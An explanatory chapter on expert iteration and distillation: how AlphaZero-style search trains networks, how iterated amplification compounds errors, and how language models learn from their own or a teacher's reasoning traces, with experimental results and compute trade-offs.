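Stockfish evaluates positions with a small network trained on the estimates of an earlier version of Stockfish. Expert iteration, the method of *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), repeats this kind of training in a loop and was first applied to the board game Hex. A tree search, the "expert", produces moves for a network, the "apprentice", to imitate. The apprentice then guides the next search, whose moves become the next training labels. The paper compares the network to quick intuition and the search to deliberate thought. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, makes the same comparison for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, but notes that nobody knows how closely the machine's processes resemble human ones.

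DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go with a cycle of this kind, from random weights and without human games. Its successor AlphaZero extended the approach to chess and shogi. Everything these programs learned already followed from the rules, which is the information puzzle discussed earlier. Each round of the cycle has five steps.

1. For a given position, the network outputs a probability P(a) for each legal move a, and a value that estimates who will win.
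2. The program explores possible continuations many times. At each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest

 Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

N(a) is the number of times the search has tried move a, N is the total for all moves, Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has found after a, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there.
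3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
4. Each position from the game becomes a training query, labelled with both the share of visits each move received and the final result of the game.
5. The newly trained network replaces the old one in the search.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. After 400 explorations, the search has visited them 40, 340 and 20 times, because the second move led to better positions than its 30 per cent probability implied. The label is each move's share of the visits, which is 10, 85 and 5 per cent, and training moves the network's probabilities towards those figures.

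A simpler game shows the benefit of repeating the cycle. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose the search looks only one move ahead, and at first the program can recognize only that an empty pile is a loss for the player to move. In the first round, the search labels piles of 1 and 2 as wins, because one move can empty them. Once the student has learned this, the search can label a pile of 3 as a loss, since every move leaves the opponent with 1 or 2. In the next round, it labels 4 and 5 as wins. Training on the first search alone would cover only piles of 1 and 2. Each search in the loop builds on the results of earlier ones, so a one-move search can eventually give the answers of a very deep one.

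### Each round and the whole

Every round of this loop fits the definition of supervised learning. After round k, the network fₖ guides a search Rₖ. The next network, fₖ₊₁, trains on pairs (x, Rₖ(x)) and the results of games, with the positions x taken from games that the same search played. With enough examples, the usual guarantee limits how often fₖ₊₁ disagrees with Rₖ on positions of that kind. It doesn't establish that Rₖ is better than Rₖ₋₁, or that either is right. In the next round, both the positions and their labels come from the new search, Rₖ₊₁, so no single distribution D describes the whole process.

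The argument about the lucky clerk still applies to each file. If somebody saved the labels from a late round, a new network could learn from them without repeating the earlier rounds. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) did this with games from a Leela training run in April 2024, keeping only those played after the program's strength had levelled off. Its network of 191 million parameters reached 2374 Elo with a single pass per move, compared with 2299 for the largest network trained on Stockfish's labels, and used about a fiftieth of the computation per move. Part of the improvement came from a design better suited to the chessboard, so the comparison doesn't show that Leela's labels are better than Stockfish's.

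Another finding from the same project supports the deflationary view. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues trained similar students on games whose searches had used two quite different kinds of network. They found that the students were almost equally strong, and concluded that a teacher's strength matters far more than the kind of network it uses. The loop is therefore needed to produce good labels where none exist yet, but a student can learn from the finished labels by ordinary supervised learning.

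Even after many rounds, the network alone is much weaker than the search it guides. Ruoss and colleagues measured these Elo ratings for AlphaZero and Leela in the same tournament as their own students.

| Network | Best move from one pass | Value of every legal move | Search with 400 explorations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's one-pass rating and 566 to Leela's. Looking just one move ahead and comparing values adds 215 and 126 points, respectively. This suggests that the extra passes account for part of the 250-point advantage that Ruoss's students trained on values had over the student trained on best moves. The size of the remaining gap between network and search, and whether more training could close it, depend on how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search, which is a separate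 question. But the loop needs some gap to continue, because a search that only repeated the network's choices would give the network nothing new to learn.

A better student network can also improve the engine that teaches it. When Monroe and colleagues put their new network into the full Leela engine, the engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger than with an older network of about the same size. In the ChessBench experiment, the teacher, Stockfish, stayed the same however good its student became.

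### Why a loop improves, and how it can fail

*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a form of approximate policy iteration, a standard method for improving a rule of behaviour step by step. In the exact version, V(s) is the expected result of following the current rule from position s, and Q(s, a) is the expected result of playing move a and then following that rule. If a new rule always chooses a move with Q(s, a) ≥ V(s), it is at least as good as the current rule from every position. This is because we can switch from the current rule to the new one a move at a time, starting with the first, and no switch lowers the expected result.

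This argument assumes exact values and an opponent who doesn't change, but AlphaZero's values are estimates and its opponent improves along with it. So the argument explains why the loop tends to improve but doesn't guarantee that it will. In practice the search has two advantages over the network. It compares many positions before choosing, which can correct errors in single evaluations, and some of its lines reach the end of the game, where the rules settle the result.

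The loop can stall when the search no longer changes the network's choices. This happens at perfect play, but it can also happen earlier if the network gives a good move such a low probability that the search never tries it. AlphaGo Zero reduced this risk by adding random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search. The loop can also stall because the network is too small, or too hard to train, to learn the moves the search finds. The labels then contain the same correction each round, but the next network still doesn't learn it.

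Errors can also persist because the search is used on too narrow a range of positions. The training positions come from the program's own games, so a mistake in a kind of position that never arises in those games doesn't affect the training loss. The puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues are probably an example. The search would have produced the right labels for almost all of them, but the loop very likely never used it on such positions. Adding them deliberately is another use of labels on request, though someone first has to discover which positions are missing.

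Errors can also spread. In the game with stones, suppose the student wrongly learns that a pile of 3 is a win for the player to move. The one-move search then labels 4 as a loss, since both moves seem to leave the opponent with a winning pile. It labels 5 and 6 as wins, 7 as a loss, and so on. The true losing piles are the multiples of 3, so this one mistake gives the wrong label to two thirds of all larger piles. Each of those labels follows correctly from the student's other answers, so checking whether the search agrees with the student would reveal only the mistake about the pile of 3.

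To recover, the loop needs labels that stay correct when the network is wrong. It can get them by returning to small piles. The search still labels a pile of 3 as a loss because it has the right values for 1 and 2, and once the student learns this, the correction spreads upwards as the error did. Final results also help because they come from the rules, not the network's estimates. They are not perfect labels, since poor play can lose a winning position, but they become more reliable as both sides improve.

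### Human judgement inside the loop

The rules of Go determine who has won, but many questions have no comparable test. Iterated amplification, the other scheme Taylor mentioned, is meant to apply a similar loop to those questions. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose building up training labels for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier ones. They describe the method as closely related to expert iteration, except that it has no external reward such as winning a game.

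*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a person answers a question with the help of a model M. The trainer teaches M to imitate Amp(M), gives the person the improved M, and repeats. For example, someone deciding whether a long contract allows a tenant to sublet could ask M about each clause and combine the answers. After training, M should be able to answer the whole question at once and help with a larger one, such as whether two contracts conflict. The person's work with M takes the place of the tree search, and M replaces the network that guides the search.

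Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of links. They trained the model using simple steps that combine answers to smaller questions, such as joining two short paths into a longer one, and never gave it the correct answers to the full problems. It learned about as well as a model trained directly on correct answers. This is evidence that such a loop can train a model when nobody has the labels. But these tasks have exact rules for splitting a problem and combining the parts, so the experiments don't show that people can reliably split up questions about contracts or harder subjects.

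The main worry is that errors may accumulate. Suppose every answer depends on two smaller answers, the person makes a mistake in combining them 1 per cent of the time, and any mistake makes the result wrong. If M starts with an error rate of 1 per cent and copies the person perfectly, the rate rises to about 3 per cent after one round, then to 7, 14 and 27 per cent over the next three. After ten rounds, nearly every answer is wrong.

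Redundancy can sometimes prevent this. If the person gets each smaller answer in three independent ways and takes the majority, the error rate stays near 1.1 per cent however many rounds there are. But answers from the same model may not be independent. If the model has wrongly learned that a pile of 3 stones is a win, it will probably give the same answer however the person words the question, and the majority will be wrong too.

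The 2020 overview combines the loop with oversight, in which Amp(M) also examines M from time to time during training. This could catch mistakes that the person can recognize with M's help, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that M also makes while helping. The final score of a Go game, by contrast, does not depend on the network's estimate.

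## Language models: training on answers and training on traces

A language model can answer a question directly or write out some reasoning first, and on many tasks its answers are better when it reasons first. The model can therefore serve as its own slow procedure. Answer-only training of a model on its own slow answers is close to what Taylor proposed on LessWrong. Trace training has been a standard way to build small reasoning models since early 2025.

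### One model as teacher and student

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried answer-only training on five tasks with Llama-2-70B-chat, a model Meta released in 2023. The title uses psychologists' names for fast, automatic judgment (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2). For each task, they ran a slow method on queries without known answers, discarded the intermediate text and kept the answers that passed a consistency test. They then fine-tuned the model on the remaining query-answer pairs, continuing its training from its existing weights. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct or, for judging, that agreed with people's verdicts.

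| Task | Quick answers | Slow method | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Questions with a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Judging which of two replies is better | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

In the last-letter task, the model joins the final letters of several words, so "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". In the slow method, the model rewrites the question in more detail, then answers the new version. After training on only 200 questions, the student was more than twice as accurate as its teacher.

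Voting explains some of this. Yu and colleagues ran the slow method eight times on each question and used the most common answer as the label. Suppose a single run is right 45 per cent of the time and no two wrong answers are the same. The right answer then wins the vote whenever it appears at least twice in the eight runs, which happens 94 per cent of the time. In practice, wrong answers do sometimes repeat, so voting helps less than this, and it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

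But the vote can't be the main explanation, because a student trained on unfiltered slow answers still scored 87.5 per cent, even though probably more than half of its labels were wrong. Mistakes that vary from run to run tend to cancel out in training, while the right answers all follow one rule. Training on a single narrow task also helps, even without slow answers. Yu and colleagues trained another copy of the model on its own quick answers, filtered by the same vote, and it scored 69.5 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. The remaining 28.5 points are the best available estimate of what the slow answers added.

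On coin flips, only training on the slow answers improved accuracy. The model is given a few short sentences stating who did and did not flip a coin, and must determine whether it is still heads up. This is the parity problem with sentences in place of a string of bits. Training on quick answers left accuracy at 54.5 per cent, slightly below its starting point, while training on slow answers raised it to 75.7 per cent, almost the teacher's level. The slow method helped partly by clarifying the question, since adding a short reminder that flipping means reversing raised the untrained model's accuracy to 66.8 per cent. The same clarification helps with every question of this kind, so a student model can learn it once.

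Judging is a harder test because the slow method does much more. It lists criteria, scores both replies on each one and averages the scores, using about 2,100 tokens per comparison. The student gives its verdict in four tokens. The untrained model often favoured a reply because of its position, and changed its verdict in 56.7 per cent of pairs when the order was swapped. The slow method changed its verdict in 30.4 per cent of pairs and the student in 12.2 per cent. Yu and colleagues had kept a label only if the slow method chose the same reply in both orders, so the training data contained few verdicts that depended on position. This filter probably explains much of why the student was more consistent than its teacher. On MT-bench, a set of conversations from a different source, the student also agreed with people more often than its teacher did (72.4 per cent against 64.5).

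### The failure on word problems

Training on answers did not help with grade-school mathematics, however. The training data was 7,461 questions from GSM8K, the set of word problems that Deng and colleagues also used, with answers chosen by a vote among ten runs. The trained model solved 7.1 per cent of new problems. The untrained model solved 7.6 per cent when it saw eight examples and answered directly, and 52.8 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning.

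Only 56.8 per cent of the training labels were correct, but a student as accurate as its labels would have solved more than half of the problems, so bad labels don't explain the result. The answer-only students of Deng and colleagues all scored above 7 per cent, with other models and training data, so that figure isn't a ceiling for immediate answers either. A more likely explanation is the one suggested for those students, that every word problem needs its own steps. Ignoring a misleading opinion is much the same operation every time, and the model can learn when to do it from a few thousand examples. It can't learn the steps of a problem it has never seen that way, and its answers of about 18 tokens left little room to work them out.

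This also limits what the successes show. The student's replies averaged 25 tokens in the last-letter task and 50 in the coin task, and a model runs one forward pass for every token it writes. The student could have written out a few letters or flips before answering. Only the judging student's replies had almost no room for such intermediate steps.

### Training on a reasoning model's text

The best-known case of trace training followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first built a version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek started from a general language model and gave it no worked solutions at this stage. R1-Zero solved 77.9 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American competition for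 strong school students. DeepSeek avoided human solutions partly because they often leave out reflection and checking, which a learner may need to see.

R1-Zero's text was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added several training stages. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in one stage, unfinished versions of R1 generated about 600,000 responses to reasoning problems. DeepSeek kept only the correct responses, added about 200,000 examples of other kinds and fine-tuned the model on the combined set. R1 was therefore trained partly on the output of its own earlier versions, in a loop that resembles AlphaZero's but uses a check on the final answer in place of the rules of Go.

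DeepSeek then trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same data. Raschka, who writes the newsletter *Ahead of AI*, says this is not distillation in the traditional sense. The smaller models learned to predict the words R1 had written, as in any other supervised fine-tuning, rather than to match their teacher's probabilities as Hinton's students did. According to *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, the student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and the one with 14 billion scored 69.7, against 79.8 for R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that the distilled models beat small models that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning.

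Far fewer traces can have a large effect. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. They fine-tuned a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on every solution, including the roughly 15 per cent with wrong answers. They then compared the fine-tuned model on AIME 2024 with three models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same Qwen model.

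| Model | Correct (%) | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.8 | 1,148 |
| Reinforcement learning (SimpleRL) | 27.3 | 1,182 |
| Reinforcement learning (ORZ) | 41.9 | 10,174 |
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 50.6 | 7,916 |
| Trained on 920 traces | 61.2 | 13,975 |

### Better data or more computing?

The last column makes it hard to tell what the traces taught. A student trained on traces also writes traces at test time. Hu and colleagues' student used 12 times as many tokens per problem as before, so both its training and its test-time compute had changed when its score rose. The theoretical results on learning from traces are about how many examples and how much computation it takes to find a rule, so a higher score from a student that also computes for longer is weak evidence for them.

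In the same experiment, the starting model got 46.9 per cent of the problems right in at least one of eight attempts, which together take about 9,200 tokens. That score assumes that somebody can recognize the right attempt. The trained student did better with one attempt of about 14,000 tokens, so extra computing in the form of separate short attempts does not match it. This comparison is limited, though, because one long attempt can build on earlier steps and return to them, which eight short ones cannot.

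The 920 solutions probably didn't teach the model much mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that it had picked up R1's habit of stopping to reconsider, and often used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". When they prevented it from writing these words, its score fell but stayed comparable, and it changed direction in other ways. The traces had apparently taught it how to use a long response, so the extra computation would be part of what it learned. But a model can also improve without writing much longer responses, since the SimpleRL model gained more than ten points while writing hardly any more than the starting model.

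Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training data directly in *NaturalThoughts*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on R1's responses to questions from many fields. One copy was trained on the full reasoning and the final answer, and another on only the final answer. They tested both on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, on which the model scored 29.0 per cent before this training.

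| Training data | Told to answer directly | Told to think carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 34.0% with 321 tokens | 32.4% with 541 tokens |
| Full traces | 36.3% with 5,134 tokens | 37.3% with 7,817 tokens |

The trace-trained student reached 37.6 per cent when Li, Emad and colleagues also forced it to begin a reasoning block. Training on final answers alone therefore gained five points, compared with 8.6 for full traces, and the answer-trained student wrote about a twenty-seventh as much text at test time. The "final answer" is R1's closing explanation, usually a few hundred tokens, so the answer-trained student had still seen a summary of the reasoning. It might have learned less from only the letter of the right option.

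The table also shows why an instruction to answer directly does not separate the effect of training from that of test-time compute. The trace-trained student still reasoned for thousands of tokens when given that instruction. When told to think carefully, the answer-trained student wrote a little more and did slightly worse, so answer-only training had left it unable to benefit from extra compute.

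Training on a mixture of traces and answers gave the best result. Li, Emad and colleagues used full traces only for questions on which R1 and a model without long reasoning disagreed, which they took as a sign of difficulty. Traces made up 36 per cent of this training set. The student scored 38.9 per cent with reasoning and 34.5 per cent when it answered briefly, using about 800 tokens. Discarding the traces for the easier questions seems not to have reduced accuracy.

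### Traces that are too long for the student

The theory assumed that the student could represent the rule behind every token of the trace, but a small model may be unable to. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that often reconsiders its steps, and the short ones from an ordinary model of the same size. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

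| Parameters of the Qwen student | Long traces | Short traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students trained on long traces presumably also write longer responses when tested. For small students, this extra computation did not make up for learning less from long traces than from short solutions. The large students' gains again combine the effects of the training data and the extra computation at test time. Llama students showed the same pattern with smaller differences, so the pattern does not depend on the short solutions coming from the students' own model family.

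A stronger teacher was not always better either. The smallest Qwen student scored 20.4 after training on solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model and 16.9 after training on solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge that the long solutions rely on. A 1.5-billion-parameter model already specialized in mathematics had a much smaller gap between long and short traces, which supports this explanation. The 3-billion-parameter student also scored 45.9 when one solution in five was long and the rest were short, higher than with either set alone. The experiment used only 7,500 problems, so it can't show whether a hundred times as many long traces would close the gap.

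### Reasoning in training, little at the test

A trainer can separate the two effects by using the reasoning in training and then testing the student without it. Gradually removing the written steps does this on small tasks. *Masked Self-Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, 2026) tried another method on Qwen3 models, which write a long trace before the solution when reasoning is on and go straight to the solution when it is off.

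Two copies of the same model act as teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and some or all of a trace it wrote earlier, and the student receives only the question. The student writes a response. At every token, training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, which reads the same response but also has the trace. If the teacher has the whole trace, it has nothing left to work out, so the student has to learn to give the solution immediately. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters when the student saw none of the trace.

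| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 86%, about 260 tokens | 29%, about 1,500 tokens |
| Teacher, reasoning on | 94%, about 2,300 tokens | 92%, about 6,000 tokens |
| Student after training | 92%, about 290 tokens | 12%, about 70 tokens |

On school mathematics, the student made up most of the difference without writing noticeably more. Test-time compute hardly changed, so better training data must explain nearly all of this gain. However, there was no control trained on the model's own quick answers, like the one Yu and colleagues used, so practice could account for some of the six points. A solution of 290 tokens also has room for several written steps. The student therefore learned to do without the long reasoning that came before the solution, not to solve word problems in a single pass.

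The student got worse at graph colouring, the task of giving every point of a network a colour so that no two linked points match. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that this task needs some written reasoning, but another of their experiments weakens that conclusion. They also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on the teacher's correct answers, with no traces, and this student coloured 88.7 per cent of the test graphs correctly with 68 tokens, almost matching the teacher's 92 per cent. So a student could learn to answer briefly, at least for familiar graphs, and the first student failed because of how it was trained.

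The ordinary student learned a narrow skill. Its training graphs needed three or four colours, and its training answers may never have used a fifth. On two sets of graphs that needed six, it scored 11.4 and 26.2 per cent, while the teacher scored 45 and 62. On school mathematics, which the model could do before this training, it now scored zero and wrote meaningless text until it reached the length limit. The logic puzzles showed the same pattern.

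Hiding only part of the trace worked better. When the first 70 per cent was hidden, the student still wrote thousands of tokens, but about half as many as the teacher. It coloured 97.5 per cent of the familiar graphs and 79.5 and 88.3 per cent of those in the two harder sets, well above the teacher's results. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same final 30 per cent of the traces gave 94.2 per cent on the familiar graphs but only 52.7 and 72.1 per cent on the harder sets. When none of the trace was hidden, however, ordinary fine-tuning did better on all three sets than training on the student's own responses.

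### Reasoning that comes back

A test with reasoning switched off is informative only if the student actually stops reasoning. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that students trained by on-policy self-distillation still reason when reasoning is switched off. As the method's inventors describe it, the teacher has reasoning on and is also given a correct solution to the problem. The student is the same model with reasoning off and no solution. The inventors attributed the student's improvement to the information the teacher could get from the solution.

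Adhinarta and colleagues varied the teacher's mode and, separately, whether they showed it the right solution, the solution to a different problem, or no solution. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on three mathematics competitions.

| Teacher's reasoning | Solution shown to the teacher | Student, reasoning off | Student, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 19.3 | 63.1 |
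| On | Right solution | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| On | Wrong problem's solution | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| On | None | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| Off | Right solution | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| Off | Wrong problem's solution | 19.1 | 64.9 |
| Off | None | 20.4 | 64.5 |

The correct solution made no useful difference. For the student with reasoning off, the result depended on whether the teacher had reasoning on. Students of a reasoning teacher wrote responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, approaching the length of the model's usual reasoning. In up to 70 per cent of responses they wrote the marker that ends a reasoning block, although no block was open. They had learned to reason even with reasoning turned off, so the gain of up to 25 points is not evidence that the model's immediate answers improved.

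With reasoning on, every version gained about two points or less. Even these gains are slightly overstated, because each figure comes from the point in training when the student scored best on the tests. This criticism does not apply to the students that Kalwar and colleagues trained on school mathematics, because their responses stayed short. Their teacher had already finished its trace, so its probabilities did not train the student to start one.

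A related method taught a student model the answers to particular programming problems but made it slightly worse at solving new ones. The method's teacher sees a successful attempt at a problem, together with any error messages. The original test could not reveal the failure because it used the same problems as the training, with some of the checks on each program held back. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two groups and trained on only one. The 8-billion-parameter student's pass rate rose 18.4 points on the training problems, even under the hidden checks, but fell 2.5 points on the new problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the pass rate on the new problems by 3.7 points.

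### The student's own mistakes

The methods in these 2026 experiments train the student on text it wrote itself because recorded demonstrations have a weakness, which robotics researchers encountered long before language models. A network that learns to steer by imitating a careful driver is trained only on views from the middle of the lane. If it drifts towards the edge, it gets a view that was not in its training data and is more likely to make another mistake.

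*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that if the student errs with probability ε per step in situations from the expert's demonstrations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. At an error rate of one in 10,000, a response of 1,000 tokens would contain 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes did not affect later tokens. If every token after the first mistake were also wrong, the average would be about 48.

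A student trained on written reasoning is in the same position. It trains on its teacher's text, but at test time it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) notes that a departure from the reference text leads to contexts that training may not have covered. This hardly affects a student that answers 4042 at once, because it has only a few tokens in which to go wrong. It mainly affects students trained on traces, and it grows with the length of the trace.

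DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. First the expert drives, and the student trains on the recording. Then the student drives, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. These pairs join the training set, the student trains again on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. After enough rounds, some version of the student satisfies

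total cost ≤ expert's cost + u × T × ε + a constant,

where ε is now the best achievable error on situations that the students themselves reached. The number u limits how much a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can steer back to the middle of the road within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. Written reasoning can often recover, because the next sentence can withdraw the last one. A chess player who has lost a queen has no such option.

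Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. The method works the same way with both, although the planner is a slow procedure in the sense used here and the human is an ordinary annotator.

### A teacher on call

*On-Policy Distillation* applies the idea to language models. The student writes a response to a question, and the teacher reads it and computes how probable it would have found each token. The penalty for a token is

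log(student's probability) − log(teacher's probability).

If the student and the teacher both give a token a probability of 50 per cent, there is no penalty. If the student gives it 50 per cent and the teacher only 1 per cent, the penalty is log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes the student less likely to write that token in that context. The average penalty over the student's own text is the KL divergence from the student's predictions to the teacher's.

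Thinking Machines illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treats it as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fall on the words that begin the misleading lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it is predictable from the preceding text. Answer-only training instead applies the whole correction to the answer. The example also shows a limit of the method, which rewards agreement with what the teacher would write next but doesn't separately check that the result is true.

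Correcting the student's own responses saves a lot of computation and data. The Qwen3 Technical Report describes a student that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on recorded responses. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 per cent in 17,920 hours of processor time, while correcting the student's own responses raised it from the same starting point to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines started with a student that scored 60 per cent after training on 400,000 recorded responses. Correcting this student's responses to about 77,000 further questions, with four responses to each, raised its score to 70 per cent. The company estimates that recorded responses alone would have required about two million questions, assuming the earlier trend continued.

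In a separate test, Thinking Machines trained a student on a single mathematics question. The student wrote 5,120 responses, the teacher graded them all, and the student came close to the teacher's score on AIME 2024. This makes more sense if the query for each token is the question plus everything the student has written so far, because one question then supplies many thousands of different queries. The teacher was a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, so the student probably had little new mathematics to learn.

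Each update still looks like supervised learning, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes DAgger as a reduction to "supervised learning with interaction". The case of the lucky clerk leaves out this interaction. The queries depend on the student's mistakes, so nobody could have chosen them in advance, and a different student would have needed corrections to different mistakes.

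For the same reason, the teacher has to be available throughout training. DeepSeek's 800,000 recorded examples contain no corrections for mistakes that R1 never made. The replication by Thinking Machines needed corrections to about 300,000 responses, which would be 300 million judgments, one per token, if the responses averaged 1,000 tokens. A person could make such judgments for a short drive in a racing game, but not this many. A second language model can, because it needs only one forward pass to read a finished response. The teacher does not reason at length about each token, so its corrections take much less computation than most slow answers.

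In some tasks even that pass is unnecessary. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a system that searches for several passages in turn to answer one question. A wrong passage stays in the query for all later searches. The trainer already has a list of the right passages and can look up the correct next choice after any mistake the student makes. The method requires a source of labels that covers whatever situation the student gets into. A slow procedure often provides one, and so does a complete list, but a hospital's record of what happened to its patients does not.

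## How much thinking at answer time can training replace?

If a network could fully match a slow procedure's results on its own, running the procedure at answer time would add nothing. But chess networks trained on the results of earlier searches still gain hundreds of Elo points from search. Researchers have measured how much extra training it takes to replace a given amount of search or written reasoning, and how well language models do when they can't write out any reasoning.

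### Training and search in Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play it using AlphaZero's method and saved copies at different stages of training. Jones then tested some of these copies on a 9 × 9 board, letting them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move. This reduction ends when the search reaches a single position per move.

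Suppose a program needs 15 seconds per move to reach a certain strength after one hour of training, one second after ten hours, and a fifteenth of a second after 100 hours. The first nine extra hours save 14 seconds per move, so by the break-even rule given earlier, the program must play about 2,300 moves to recover them. The next 90 hours save less than a second per move, and recovering them takes about 347,000 moves. Even if every tenfold increase in training cuts thinking time by the same factor, each increase therefore needs 150 times as many moves as the last to break even.

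Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily. The difference, Jones suggested, is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

These networks learned only from their own searches and the results of their games, so the exchange rate comes closer to measuring the effect of training on slow answers than any figure for language models does. But the extra training compute went into larger networks as well as more labels, and the rate does not separate their effects.

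In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex measurements and found that training replaced search less efficiently as the programs got stronger. Ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search in weak programs, but in strong ones it took 40 times the training to replace about 13 times the search. Larger networks alone could not bring the programs closer than 500 Elo points to perfect play without more search. A player 500 points below perfect play should score only about 5 per cent against a perfect opponent, so training these networks fell well short of replacing search completely.

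### Exchange rates for language models

For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that a developer could cut training compute by a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. They had no measurement of this tradeoff for chain of thought. Two years later, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that early reasoning models performed as well as an ordinary model would with about ten times the pre-training compute. Reasoning models had also received extra training, so this estimate combines the effects of training and thinking.

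*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares published results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 per cent, and those trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14. A smaller model also usually uses less computing per token, so the ratio in total computing is probably lower. The models also differ in age and design, and newer ones tend to do more with the same number of tokens.

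Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b avoids the difference in age, because they were released on the same day. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, each extra token raised its score about five times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder tests. On hard problems, more training can therefore make further thinking more useful instead of replacing it. Scores also levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, so a model with less training can't always catch up by thinking for longer.

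*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tested in a controlled experiment whether a larger student model can do without written reasoning. One teacher answered the same questions with its reasoning switched on and off, and students of five sizes trained on one kind of response or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a student with 3 billion parameters trained on reasoning scored 55.4 per cent, while one with 14 billion parameters trained on answers without reasoning scored 53.6. But the reasoning students wrote far more, and for the same total computing, a larger student without reasoning usually did at least as well. The main exceptions were open-ended tasks with students of 7 billion parameters or more.

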